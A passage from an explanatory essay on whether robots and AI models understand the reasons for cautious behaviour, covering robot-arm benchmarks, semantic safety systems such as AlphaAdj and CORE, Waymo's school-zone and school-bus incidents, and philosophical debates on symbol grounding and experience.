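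The more serious limitation is that the models failed a test of something their robot training had given them no reason to learn. LIBERO gives every object the same density, so in the training recordings heavier objects were always bigger, and no recording showed the same carton at two weights. Xu suggests that robot recordings in general capture whether a task succeeded but not whether the movement suited the object, so one way of lifting may work for nearly every object.

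### Robots that do adapt

Singh and Kanjilal tried to train a network to adapt its movements rather than replay them. They used a simulator to generate over 130,000 new demonstrations from LIBERO's. In nearly all of them, the objects and furniture had new positions and orientations, so a network could not match them by remembering a path. Their system, RageVLA, also has a separate component that lists the objects in view with their positions and passes this list to the part that moves the arm. RageVLA has 0.21 billion weights, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5.

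RageVLA succeeded in 59% of attempts when objects swapped places and 52% when the task changed. In the test with increasing distances, it still succeeded in 86.5% of attempts with the item 28 cm away, compared with about 11% for π0.5.

To check that the listed positions were guiding the arm, Singh and Kanjilal gave each object another object's position and left the camera images unchanged. In LIBERO's original layouts, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A remembered movement would still have worked in those layouts, so the arm must have been using the list. The internal-model account requires this kind of causal evidence. But the designers included the list of positions and trained that component with correct answers from the simulator, so the network did not have to learn on its own that positions matter.

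*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that reasons in text before it answers. The model learned to operate a simulated arm by trial and error, without demonstrations, and earned a reward only when it completed the whole task. At each step, it receives the camera images, writes out its reasoning and states where the gripper should go next. Conventional software then moves the arm there.

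Its success on the standard LIBERO tasks rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which Tang and colleagues did not train for these tasks, reached 80.6% and 76.2% when allowed to reason the longest. These scores are well below π0.5's 97%, but the order reverses when the arm has to do something different. The table compares average success rates on LIBERO-PRO with those on the standard LIBERO tasks.

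| Change | π0.5 | RageVLA | Trained reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard tasks) | 97% | 96% | 74% |
| Objects restyled | 96% | 72% | 60% |
| Instruction reworded | 96% | 93% | 73% |
| Objects swapped | 21% | 59% | 58% |
| Task changed | 1%, or 26% in the re-run | 52% | 57% |

Tang and colleagues compare their reasoning model's 57% on changed tasks with the published figure for π0.5, which was under 1%. Given the fault in the test, 26% is probably the better comparison. The reasoning model's lead is then about 31 percentage points instead of 57, which is still substantial. The fault can't explain the reasoning model's own score, since a robot given the old instructions would hardly ever have completed the new tasks.

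The model also transferred some of its skill to equipment it had never used. After further training in simulation on lifting objects and pushing blocks into a row, it succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts at these tasks on a real two-armed robot, while the original Qwen model succeeded in none.

This flexibility takes time. Even on very fast hardware, each step took about 4.3 seconds of reasoning, and when Tang and colleagues made the model reason less, its success on the standard tasks fell to 21.9%. At 1.5 m/s, the pavement robot would travel nearly 6.5 m in 4.3 seconds. A model like this could plan a careful route past a row of parked vans, but it would be too slow to brake when a child runs out.

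### Narrow training or a limit of the network

The reasoning model is a neural network trained only on LIBERO's ordinary layouts and tasks, yet it kept about three quarters of its success when objects swapped places or the task changed. So if understanding a task means being able to adapt to changes of this kind, some people are wrong to conclude from other models' failures on LIBERO-PRO that neural networks cannot understand what they are doing.

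A narrower and more plausible claim is that networks which learn by imitation, and go straight from an image to a movement, can't learn to adapt the way people do. The obvious objection is that these networks had very narrow training. Their recordings showed each task in almost the same layout, the picture alone revealed the instruction, and an object's weight always matched its size, so it's unsurprising that the networks learned no more than they needed.

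But a person who watched 50 demonstrations of the same movement would still reach for the bottle if it were 28 cm to the left, because people already know a great deal about bottles and reaching. Most VLAs also start with broad knowledge from images and text, and as Singh and Kanjilal point out, this did not stop them from memorising. Narrow training explains why the networks didn't learn to adapt from the recordings, but not why what they already knew helped so little.

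RageVLA's results support both sides. Training on varied layouts, with a design that made use of them, greatly improved its success with moved objects. The improvement did not extend to changes in the objects' colours and textures, which Singh and Kanjilal had not varied in training. When those changed, its success rate fell to 72% on average and to 45% in the hardest group of tasks. Similarly, a company that added hundreds of mannequins to its pavement robot's training might get a robot that ignores mannequins but still slows for posters.

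An experiment could separate the two explanations. Engineers would train several copies of one network on the same number of recordings, adding more kinds of variation for each copy: positions only, then positions and weights, then wording and lighting as well. They would test every copy on a kind of change that none of the recordings contained, such as slippery objects. If the copies with more varied training did better on this test, narrow data would be the main problem. If training on each kind of variation helped only with that kind of change, however many kinds the engineers added, the fault would more likely lie in the network's design or in learning by imitation.

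None of these studies makes that comparison. Singh and Kanjilal changed the data and the design together and did not measure their effects separately. The reasoning model differs from π0.5 in size, training method and use of written reasoning, any of which could account for its flexibility.

A small extension of Xu's test would be decisive for weight. Demonstrators would lift the same cartons at many weights, moving slowly when the cartons were heavy, and the instructions would mention the contents. The engineers would then give the network instructions with phrases that had never appeared in training, such as "the carton packed with coins" and "the carton packed with feathers". A network that had only learned to slow down for the word "full" would lift both cartons the same way, while one that had connected contents with weight, and weight with lifting, would slow down for the coins.

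## Evidence from robots and cars that slow for people

A person and a stack of boxes can take up the same space on a pavement, but a robot needs to drive quite differently around each. A robot that measures only distances will treat them the same, much as the arms in Xu's study lifted full and empty cartons the same way. Some research groups now build robots that adjust for the difference. Driverless taxis face the same problem every day on public roads, where regulators have documented some of their failures in detail.

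### Safety that depends on what things are

Engineers have traditionally called a robot safe if it avoids certain physical states, such as touching an obstacle or pressing too hard on a person. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) contrasts this with semantic safety, which covers constraints based on what things are and what may happen to them. For example, a robot should cut up a blueberry before giving it to a one-year-old, and should keep blankets off space heaters. Neither rule specifies a distance or a force. To follow the first, a robot needs some link between blueberries, eating and very small children.

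There is no sharp line between the two kinds of safety, because semantic mistakes cause physical harm. Sinha and colleagues arrange constraints along a spectrum by how much they depend on context and how long the harm takes to occur. A blanket may take an hour to catch fire, while a child who steps out from behind a van can be hurt within a second. The child's injury comes from an ordinary collision, but anticipating it requires knowing that a van can hide a child who may step out.

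Nobody can list all such constraints in advance, and recordings are a poor source of them. Most robot recordings show experts succeeding, and Sinha and colleagues point out that recording dangerous situations may mean putting people in danger. No company will stage near misses between its delivery robot and children, for example. Designers therefore use models trained on text and images, which have already learned a lot about things like babies and blueberries.

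In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) had a language model list objects found in various settings and rate every pair for risk from 1 to 5, with a type of hazard and a rationale. When the robot moves one object past another, the system matches what the camera shows to the nearest entry in the list and retrieves its rating and rationale. It combines the rating with an estimate, learned from seven short videos, of how far apart a person keeps such objects. The robot can therefore give a reason for keeping a cup of water away from a laptop, but only the rating and the distance estimate affect its path.

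Researchers can also test the borrowed knowledge directly. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests how well models judge what a robot should do in undesirable situations, some of them generated from hospital injury reports. But a robot may still hand over the blueberry whole even if its model recommends cutting it up.

### One number for caution

AlphaAdj, a system from the University of Virginia, connects such judgements to a robot's wheels. Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, start with a conventional safety filter that knows the position and size of each obstacle. If d is the distance from the robot's centre to the obstacle's centre and R is their combined radius, the filter calculates

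h = d² − R²,

which is zero when the two touch. It then limits how fast h may fall, to at most α times its current value. A small α makes the robot approach slowly and leave more room. For a robot heading straight at an obstacle, the rule gives a top speed of

α(d² − R²)/2d.

AlphaAdj is new in using a vision-language model to set α. About 12 times a second, it sends a camera image to Qwen2.5-VL, which has 7 billion weights, with a prompt to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the robot should yield and avoid "imposing on, disturbing or crowding" what it sees. To save time, the program averages the possible first digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, instead of waiting for a written answer. If the model gives equal probability to 0.4 and 0.6, for example, the score is 0.5. Each score arrives after about 0.16 s, and the filter keeps steering 60 times a second in the meantime.

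Chen and Chandra tested the score in a simulator by putting different things in the same place and giving the filter the same obstacle size each time.

| What the camera showed | Caution score |
|---|---|
| Cardboard box | 0.357 |
| Warehouse pallet | 0.388 |
| Cart | 0.470 |
| Barrel | 0.479 |
| One person | 0.513 |
| Three people close together | 0.544 |
| Hospital bed | 0.553 |
| Two people | 0.567 |
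| Three people spread across the path | 0.607 |

A higher score lowers α, which has a cap set by distance and speed. At the robot's full speed of 0.5 m/s, well clear of obstacles, the cap is 0.3. The paper's formula then gives an α of about 0.223 for the box and 0.145 for the person. If the combined radius is 1 m and the obstacle is 3 m away, the robot may approach the box at 0.30 m/s and the person at 0.19 m/s. Without the score, it could approach either at 0.4 m/s.

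In complete runs with AlphaAdj, the robot left 1.546 m between itself and a person, and 1.141 m between itself and a harmless object in the same spot. Three systems that used only positions and movement did not distinguish between the two. The extra room was useful in a test where a person stood still among other obstacles until the robot was on its way, then began to walk. AlphaAdj avoided the person in every trial, while the other three hit them every time. Chen and Chandra also ran AlphaAdj on a real wheeled robot, which steered around a person before continuing to its goal.

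AlphaAdj does more than detect people. It scored three people spread across the path higher than three in a cluster, so arrangement matters as well as number, and it scored a hospital bed higher than one person. Chen and Chandra consider the bed's score appropriate because the prompt is about yielding to whatever is there and a bed can move. But the reason to give a bed room depends on whether a patient is in it or a nurse is about to push it. If the scores reflected that reason, an empty bed against a wall would score much lower than an occupied one in a corridor. The experiment didn't compare the two, so it doesn't show whether AlphaAdj responds to the reason for caution.

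The differences are also small, with one person scoring only 0.034 more than a barrel. Chen and Chandra tested GPT-5.6, a stronger model that is too slow to guide the robot, on five matched pairs of images, each with a person in one image and an object in the other. The average gap between person and object was 0.80, compared with 0.14 for Qwen, but a model that only distinguished people from objects would also produce a large gap.

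The paper calls its figures only "humans" and gives no score for a child, so it is unclear whether the system would leave more room for a toddler than for an adult, who is less likely to dash out. It also doesn't include cases that would distinguish between the pavement robot's possible rules, such as a poster or a mannequin. AlphaAdj doesn't predict where people will go, and its vision model affects the wheels only through one number, which can make the robot more cautious but never less cautious than the cap allows. Even if a model understood why a falling toddler calls for speed, it couldn't convey that through this number.

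### Rules written on the spot

CORE, from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, passes on more than a number. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, wanted a robot to work out safety rules in places it had never seen, without a map or a list of hazards. A vision-language model examines the camera image, writes a short justification and then states rules using four operators:

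- ON, for surfaces such as a floor or a lawn;
- NEAR, for solid objects the robot might hit;
- AROUND, for things whose surroundings are dangerous or private;
- BETWEEN, for gaps that a row of objects closes off.

Given an image of a wet-floor sign, the model should write AROUND(wet_floor_sign). A second network finds the sign in the image, and the system marks the area around it on a grid of the floor. A safety filter like AlphaAdj's then keeps the robot out of that area.

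In BETWEEN, the same label calls for different behaviour in different settings. A line of traffic cones means the area behind it is closed, even though a robot could easily fit between two cones, whereas scattered cones don't mean this. The model is prompted to judge the arrangement as well as the object, which is much closer to responding to the reason for the behaviour.

In simulation, the robot attempted each of 12 tasks five times. In six tasks, its ordinary controller steered it into danger, for example past a line of cones, close to a working forklift or close to a person in a hospital. In the other six, the route was harmless and the robot had to complete it, so a system could not score well by stopping for everything. CORE succeeded in 28 of the 30 dangerous runs and 29 of the 30 harmless ones. A filter that only avoided obstacles completed every harmless run but failed in all the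 dangerous ones.

The most informative comparison was with a version of CORE that couldn't see. It had the same instructions, but a language model wrote its rules before the robot set off. It prevented only 5 of the 30 dangerous runs, so CORE's success depended on applying general knowledge about hazards to the scene. On a real four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 dangerous runs and 13 of 15 harmless ones. Most failures there came from locating things wrongly rather than choosing the wrong rules.

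Ravichandran and colleagues also tested whether writing a justification affects the model's accuracy. On 100 test images, the model identified unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time and safe ones 91% of the time. Without the justification, its accuracy fell to 77% and 61%. So the justification affects the model's answers, unlike the rationales in the table of risky pairs. But the improvement may come from the extra computation the model gets to identify what is in the scene as it writes, rather than from the reasons it gives.

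A model's reasons and behaviour can agree and both be wrong. In a hospital corridor, the model missed a plainly visible wet-floor sign. It reasoned soundly from that mistake, writing that no AROUND rule was necessary because there were no hazards, and the robot drove on. Sinha and colleagues describe the opposite danger, in which a robot behaves correctly "for the wrong internal reasons" and so gives no warning of when it will fail.

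The model's grasp of reasons also comes partly from its designers. The prompt lists the kinds of thing that call for caution, including objects that make their surroundings dangerous and anything that commands a "buffer of respect". The model has to recognise examples, such as wet floors and forklifts, that the prompt doesn't mention. But it didn't depend on the full instructions. It still identified 80% of unsafe regions when Ravichandran and colleagues replaced the detailed logic with a brief description of the task and the operators. None of the 12 tasks contained scattered cones, so they didn't test whether the model can distinguish a barrier from a few cones left lying about.

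Part of the reason for a rule does not affect how the robot moves. For an AROUND rule, CORE widens the object's outline in the image by the same setting, whether the object is a forklift, a sign or a person. A child would get no more room than an adult of the same apparent size, even if the justification said that children are unpredictable. The tasks included one with a person and none with a child.

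CORE's formal guarantee also depends on how the model fails. Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that the robot should complete at least 90% of its journeys without entering an unsafe area. They assume that the model has a 75% chance of detecting a hazard each time it looks, in any setting, so a second or third look can make up for a miss. If the model instead detected every hazard in three quarters of settings and none in the rest, its average would be the same, but looking again wouldn't help and the guarantee would fall to 75%. Similarly, another look would help a driver who sometimes overlooks a child, but not one who never realises that children matter.

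CORE takes over four seconds to analyze the scene and produce a set of rules. The robot in these tests moved at no more than 0.35 m/s, so it could travel about 1.5 m before the next set arrived. CORE also discards measurements from within 3 m, because nearby obstacles block the camera's view. It can identify a warehouse aisle as a place where the robot should move slowly, but the robot needs a separate, faster system to react to a child who runs out in front of it.

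### The collision in Santa Monica

Waymo's driverless taxis are engineered systems with learned parts, not prompted generative models, so their record is not direct evidence about generative AI. But they have to slow for real children far more often than any laboratory robot does, and their failures help to distinguish two abilities that people often confuse.

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large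 SUV ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her with its front right corner. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimates from its model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the difference is important, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed and is more than five times as great at 14 mph as at 6 mph. The trade publication The Robot Report noted that the comparison was difficult to verify because Waymo had released no video.

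Even if one accepts the comparison, it concerns only what happened after the girl came into view. It compares how well the car and a human driver would brake in the same situation, presumably at the same speed, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph in the first place.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" given its surroundings. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that began the investigation, lists a school at drop-off time, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. No child was yet visible in the car's path, so the question is about anticipation.

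A small change in speed could have made the difference. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every metre. By Waymo's figures, the car's fell from 17² to 6² before contact, so a car that braked equally hard from the same place could have stopped from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph.

Allowing for reaction time strengthens the point. By a rough estimate from Waymo's figures, the car would have stopped short of her if it had been going 15 mph. The estimate ignores that a slower car would have reached that spot a little later, when she might already have crossed. But it illustrates how much anticipation can help. Hard braking from 17 mph still left an impact speed of 6 mph, which starting 2 mph slower could have removed.

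The 15 mph figure matches a speed limit near the crash site. The NTSB reports that the crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. A driver who slows because of the sign is allowed to speed up at the boundary, but one who slows because children may run out has no reason to, since the queue of cars and the children are still there 12 m further on.

The Waymo was going 17 mph at the moment of the crash, well below the limit, so we can't conclude that it was just obeying signs. It may have been keeping its speed down because of the queue or the children, or it may still have been accelerating after the corner. We can't tell which from its speed alone, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

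A system could react very well but anticipate poorly. A car with sensors covering every direction and a computer that monitors them without lapses will reduce the speed of many collisions, even if it has no representation of why children gather outside schools at half past eight. Conversely, an elderly driver with slow reflexes may understand the street perfectly, drive slowly and never need to brake hard.

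### Stopping for a school bus and driving on

In the United States, a school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and other drivers must wait until it has finished. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that drove around a stopped bus and past its extended arms while students were getting off. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 such incidents. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car passed the bus.

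These cars often did stop at first. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers a recall of 3,067 vehicles, Waymo explained why they then drove on. Its engineers had designed the cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including buses. In an August 2025 software release, they changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way.

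Each skill was appropriate in the right situation. A car should stop for a school bus that is letting children off, and it should move if it is blocking a bus that is ready to leave. The mistake was about which situation the car was in, which is the same kind of context that matters for the pavement robot. A driver who knows that the bus has stopped so that children can cross also knows that it isn't waiting for the driver to move.

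Waymo's remedy was to stop the cars from putting the second concern above the first while the lights are flashing or the arm is out. This corrects the behaviour but may not teach the car the reason for it. That may be sensible, since the law also gives drivers a fixed rule so that they don't have to judge whether a child is about to cross. But a fixed rule protects children only in the situations it names. A car that waits for the stop arm may still pull out past a city bus while a class on a school trip is getting off.

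The cars received the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district recorded five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made changes to solve the problem.

Another incident, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", although the lights were flashing and the arms were out, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus too.

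The car stopped and asked the right question, but the person who answered was wrong, despite presumably being able to explain why drivers stop for school buses. The other drivers who passed probably knew the reason too. The incident therefore does not prove that the car failed to understand school buses. As in the imaginary case of the pavement robot and its operator, a system can perform worse than its best part, and people who understand a rule can still break it.

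On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, it covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The inquiry will have to establish what caused the later incidents. If human assistants' mistakes caused them, they would be weak evidence about how well the car itself understood the situation. If the cars had put another new concern ahead of the flashing lights, that would suggest that Waymo had corrected one conflict between rules and left similar ones in place.

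### What a crash record can't settle

Neither a collision nor a clean record proves whether a driver has understanding. Some collisions are unavoidable, as when a child runs out too close for anyone to stop. NPR reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do in the same cities, and adds that independent analyses support the broader claim that the cars are safer. A parent choosing between a Waymo and a human driver has good reason to care more about that figure than about understanding. But quick braking, careful anticipation and never being drunk would all lower the number of crashes, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

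A car's behavior before anything goes wrong is better evidence. In 2025, Waymo's fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week, so its records should contain many passes along the same streets under different conditions. Engineers could compare a car's speed beside a queue of parked vehicles at half past eight on a school day with its speed beside a similar queue during the summer holidays. They could use only passes on which no child ran out, so that braking skill would not affect the comparison.

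If the car went slower on school days, researchers would still need to find out why. It might be responding to the likelihood of a hidden child running out, or it might be following a map of school zones and a timetable. To tell which, they could test it in places that no map marks, such as a park on the afternoon of a children's football tournament, and on days when the map is misleading, such as an election day when the school is a polling station, closed to pupils, and the people getting out of the parked cars are all adults. A car that relied on the map would slow down at the polling station but not at the park, while one that responded to the likelihood of a child running out would do the reverse.

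## Whether understanding needs a body, experience or something at stake

If a delivery robot slowed beside the football tournament and drove normally past the polling station, most people who judge understanding by behaviour would say it understood why to slow. If engineers also showed that its network tracked hidden children and used that information to set its speed, most people who look for an internal model would agree. Some philosophers would still disagree, because they think understanding requires something more, such as a connection to the things the robot's inner states are supposed to be about, some experience of fear and pain, or a stake in what happens.

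### Words that lead only to other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad compared a computer program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up a word, finds characters she can't read, looks those up and finds more. A Chinese speaker could read meaning into the program's output, but as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) explains, Harnad called this meaning "parasitic" on the speaker's own knowledge. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) restates the demand that symbols be grounded, applying it to systems whose representations have statistical connections to one another but none to the world.

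Unlike Searle, Harnad proposed a solution. A basic set of symbols would get its meaning from two kinds of non-symbolic inner state. One preserves the pattern that an object makes on the senses, and the other picks out the features that members of a category share. Once a system has this basic set, according to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), it can produce the rest by combining symbols. In Harnad's example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse". Similarly, a robot that could recognise children and vans might learn from words what a child hidden behind a van is, which would be useful because its cameras can't see a hidden child.

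In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that Harnad's question is narrower than Searle's. Harnad asked how a system's symbols could mean anything without a human interpreter, whether or not the system understands them. Answering Harnad's question might therefore be only a step towards understanding.

### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) apply Harnad's argument to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. These intentions are about something outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. A model trained only on text never encounters these intentions, so they argue that it can't learn meaning.

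In their example, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns to predict one islander's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers the other islander itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it gives a stock reply, "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from the couple of sticks she has. The octopus can't help. When Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

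This has proved a poor prediction of what models would be able to say. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Bender and Koller had already argued that more text wouldn't help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But their argument assumes that the octopus could succeed only by memorising, and language models have since solved problems for which nobody had published an answer.

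The octopus example may still work as an argument about meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a version in which the islanders might never notice the octopus, and its messages still seem to mean nothing to it, though no conversation could settle whether that impression is right.

Even if it is, the octopus argument doesn't cover the delivery robot, because Bender and Koller limit it to systems that learn from text alone. They say a model trained on English text and many photographs, with nothing connecting the two, couldn't tell how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from data that did connect them. Robot training provides such data by pairing instructions with images and movements. But the network may still not learn the connection, as happened with the robot that followed the camera's position and ignored its instructions.

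### Meaning as a role among concepts

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that a word's meaning does not depend on what it refers to. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. They would also recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, or one that customers paid for and tracked entirely online. These things are stamps roughly because someone pays for them so that a letter will be delivered.

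On this view, a concept's meaning comes mostly from its relations to other concepts, and reference is one optional part. The octopus may know a lot about coconuts even though it doesn't know what one looks like. Similarly, people had a meaningful concept of water before they discovered its chemical composition.

Language models do seem to learn some of these relations. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models trained only on text represent colour words in an arrangement that matches how people perceive the colours. They also describe an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3 a few direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a grid made of text. GPT-3 then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers rotated the grid, but it failed when they scrambled which word went with which direction.

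Relations among words alone can't be enough for a robot, though. If its network had the meanings of "left" and "right" swapped throughout, all the relations among its words would be intact, but the robot would turn the wrong way. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many sets of concepts are coherent, so something outside the set has to determine which one fits our world.

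GPT-3 needed only a few examples to place the other directions, which suggests that a little outside help may teach a model a lot. This brings Piantadosi and Hill closer to Harnad than they first appear, because Harnad also thought that most words could get their meaning from other words, provided some had a direct connection to the world. The robot could learn from text that children run after balls, but it would need its cameras to recognise a gap of 0.6 m beside a van.

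### Contact through history and function

Coelho Mollo and Millière think even a model trained on text can have states that are about the world. They object that Harnad's solution connects symbols to sensory states without explaining what makes those states about anything.

Their own explanation comes from theories of how brain states represent things. Smoke carries information about fire, because fire causes it, but smoke by itself doesn't represent fire. A state represents something only if a system uses the information the state carries. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong, and that depends on its history. Evolution selected certain nerve cells in the visual system because they respond to edges, so detecting edges is their function. If such a cell responds when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

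A language model gets its information about the world through the people who wrote its training text. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on what others have told them, but they are still thoughts about uranium. Learning to predict the next word gives a model only the function of predicting words correctly. But developers often train it further on human ratings that reward truthful answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the function of stating facts correctly, so it can misrepresent the world as well as choose an unlikely word.

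One objection is that people can learn about uranium from others only because they already understand many words through direct experience. Another is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so training may give the model the function of satisfying raters. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the grounding that matters is a connection to things in the world, but considers the problem unsolved.

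The pavement robot meets these conditions more easily than a language model does. Light from real children reaches its camera, and it was penalised in training for choosing the wrong speed on a real street. Its history still does not settle whether a given state is about children or small upright shapes. Engineers could reduce this ambiguity by using more varied recordings, then checking that the state responds to children, affects the robot's speed and developed in training because it did so. They could then show that a future robot has contact with the world, at least by this standard. But Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a system with such states understands anything, and they doubt that the states are enough for understanding.

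### What cameras and motors add

Searle thought that cameras would only give a program more symbols to process. According to *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015), sensors and motors also seem to provide a causal connection between the outside world and a system's internal processing.

Coelho Mollo and Millière test this idea with an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything millions of people perceive and do from birth. A network then learns to predict what comes next in the recordings. The network would richly connect words to sights, sounds and movements, but like a language model, it would have learned everything from other people's contact with the world. They conclude that a body and senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for having states that are about the world.

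The pavement robot's training was more like this than like a childhood, because it learned from recordings of what the operators saw and did. It now sees the results of its own movements, but its weights no longer change in response. Similarly, Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a software agent gets feedback on what "delete" means when it deletes a file and then can't open it, but that this changes its weights only if developers use the episode for further training. They know of no test of whether acting in the world changes how such a model represents meaning. They also report that models trained on images as well as text have struggled with relations as simple as "left of" and "under", so visual input doesn't guarantee improvement either.

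Children may learn more language from other people than from their senses alone. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In another study, toddlers learned the names of objects from someone who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.

*New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), describes how Prasanna Vijayaraghavan and colleagues trained a network to learn language together with movement. They trained it on video of a robot arm moving coloured blocks, the angles of the arm's joints, and instructions such as "put red on blue". The network had to predict the video and joint angles from an instruction. It also had to produce the instruction from the video and angles.

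The researchers varied the number of word combinations in the network's training data, up to 40 combinations of five colours and eight verb phrases. With fewer combinations, the network made larger errors, especially on combinations that were not in the training data. It also learned a word better when the word appeared in more contexts.

This result is evidence that varied training helps, as it did for the robot arms that had to reach for objects in new positions. It doesn't show whether movement also helped. Researchers could test that by training the same network on the same videos and instructions without the joint angles, and seeing whether it handled new combinations less well. Vijayaraghavan also says that the network needs much less training data than a language model, though it makes more mistakes. But a network that learns about a few blocks has far less to learn than one that has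 to discuss almost anything, so the body can't explain all of the difference in data.

### Knowing what fear is like

OIST also suggests that the word "suffering" would carry more emotional weight for a network that learned it through embodied experience than for a language model. This goes well beyond the experiment, in which the network received video and joint angles, neither of which is pain. A system can have a body without having feelings, so the claim that understanding requires experience needs its own argument.

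Chen and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter may be able to define the word, but she hasn't had the experience. Fear might be similar. A robot could predict that a girl who was nearly hit would cry, cling to her father and refuse to cross the road the next day. Someone who agreed with Turner could say that the robot still doesn't understand her fear, and so is missing part of the reason to slow down.

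The best-known argument of this kind is Frank Jackson's, from 1982. He imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she does, a robot could not learn what fear is like from any amount of information about fear. David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities, such as being able to imagine red, rather than learning a new fact. But even if Lewis is right, a robot that had never felt fear might lack the corresponding abilities.

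A common reply is that feelings are a poor guide to understanding. Chen and colleagues note that people often feel they understand something when they don't. This is a good reason to deny that understanding is the feeling of having understood, but it doesn't answer the mother, who is talking about the experience of love. Even if someone is badly wrong about how well they understand bicycles, it could still be true that nobody understands fear without having felt it.

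Chen and colleagues suggest a better reply. Experiencing love might be the only way to form a good internal model of it, but understanding love would consist in having the model. If a machine could form an equally good model in another way, perhaps from what people in love have written and done, it would understand love too. A nurse who was born unable to feel pain could learn from her patients which injuries hurt most, how pain changes the way they move and what relieves it. She would seem to understand their pain partly, but also to be missing something.

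Whether the robot needs experience depends largely on what it is supposed to understand. It can connect speed with stopping distance, and a collision with a broken leg, without any experience of fear. But experience may be necessary for understanding what a near miss is like for the child. Chen and colleagues mention a case where imagination seems to help with an impersonal fact. The Sun's volume is about 1.3 million times the Earth's, and people grasp this better when they see a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Some of what they gain is an ability, such as noticing when a diagram has the wrong proportions, and a machine could do that without picturing anything.

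There is no agreed way to find out whether a machine has experiences. Van Duijn and colleagues describe self-reports as weak evidence, and a model trained on human writing can describe fear fluently whether or not it feels any. Researchers can check whether a system has features that theories of consciousness treat as important, but the theories disagree about which features those are. If understanding why to slow down requires experience, nobody can currently show that a robot meets that requirement, however well it drives.

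### The driver who doesn't care

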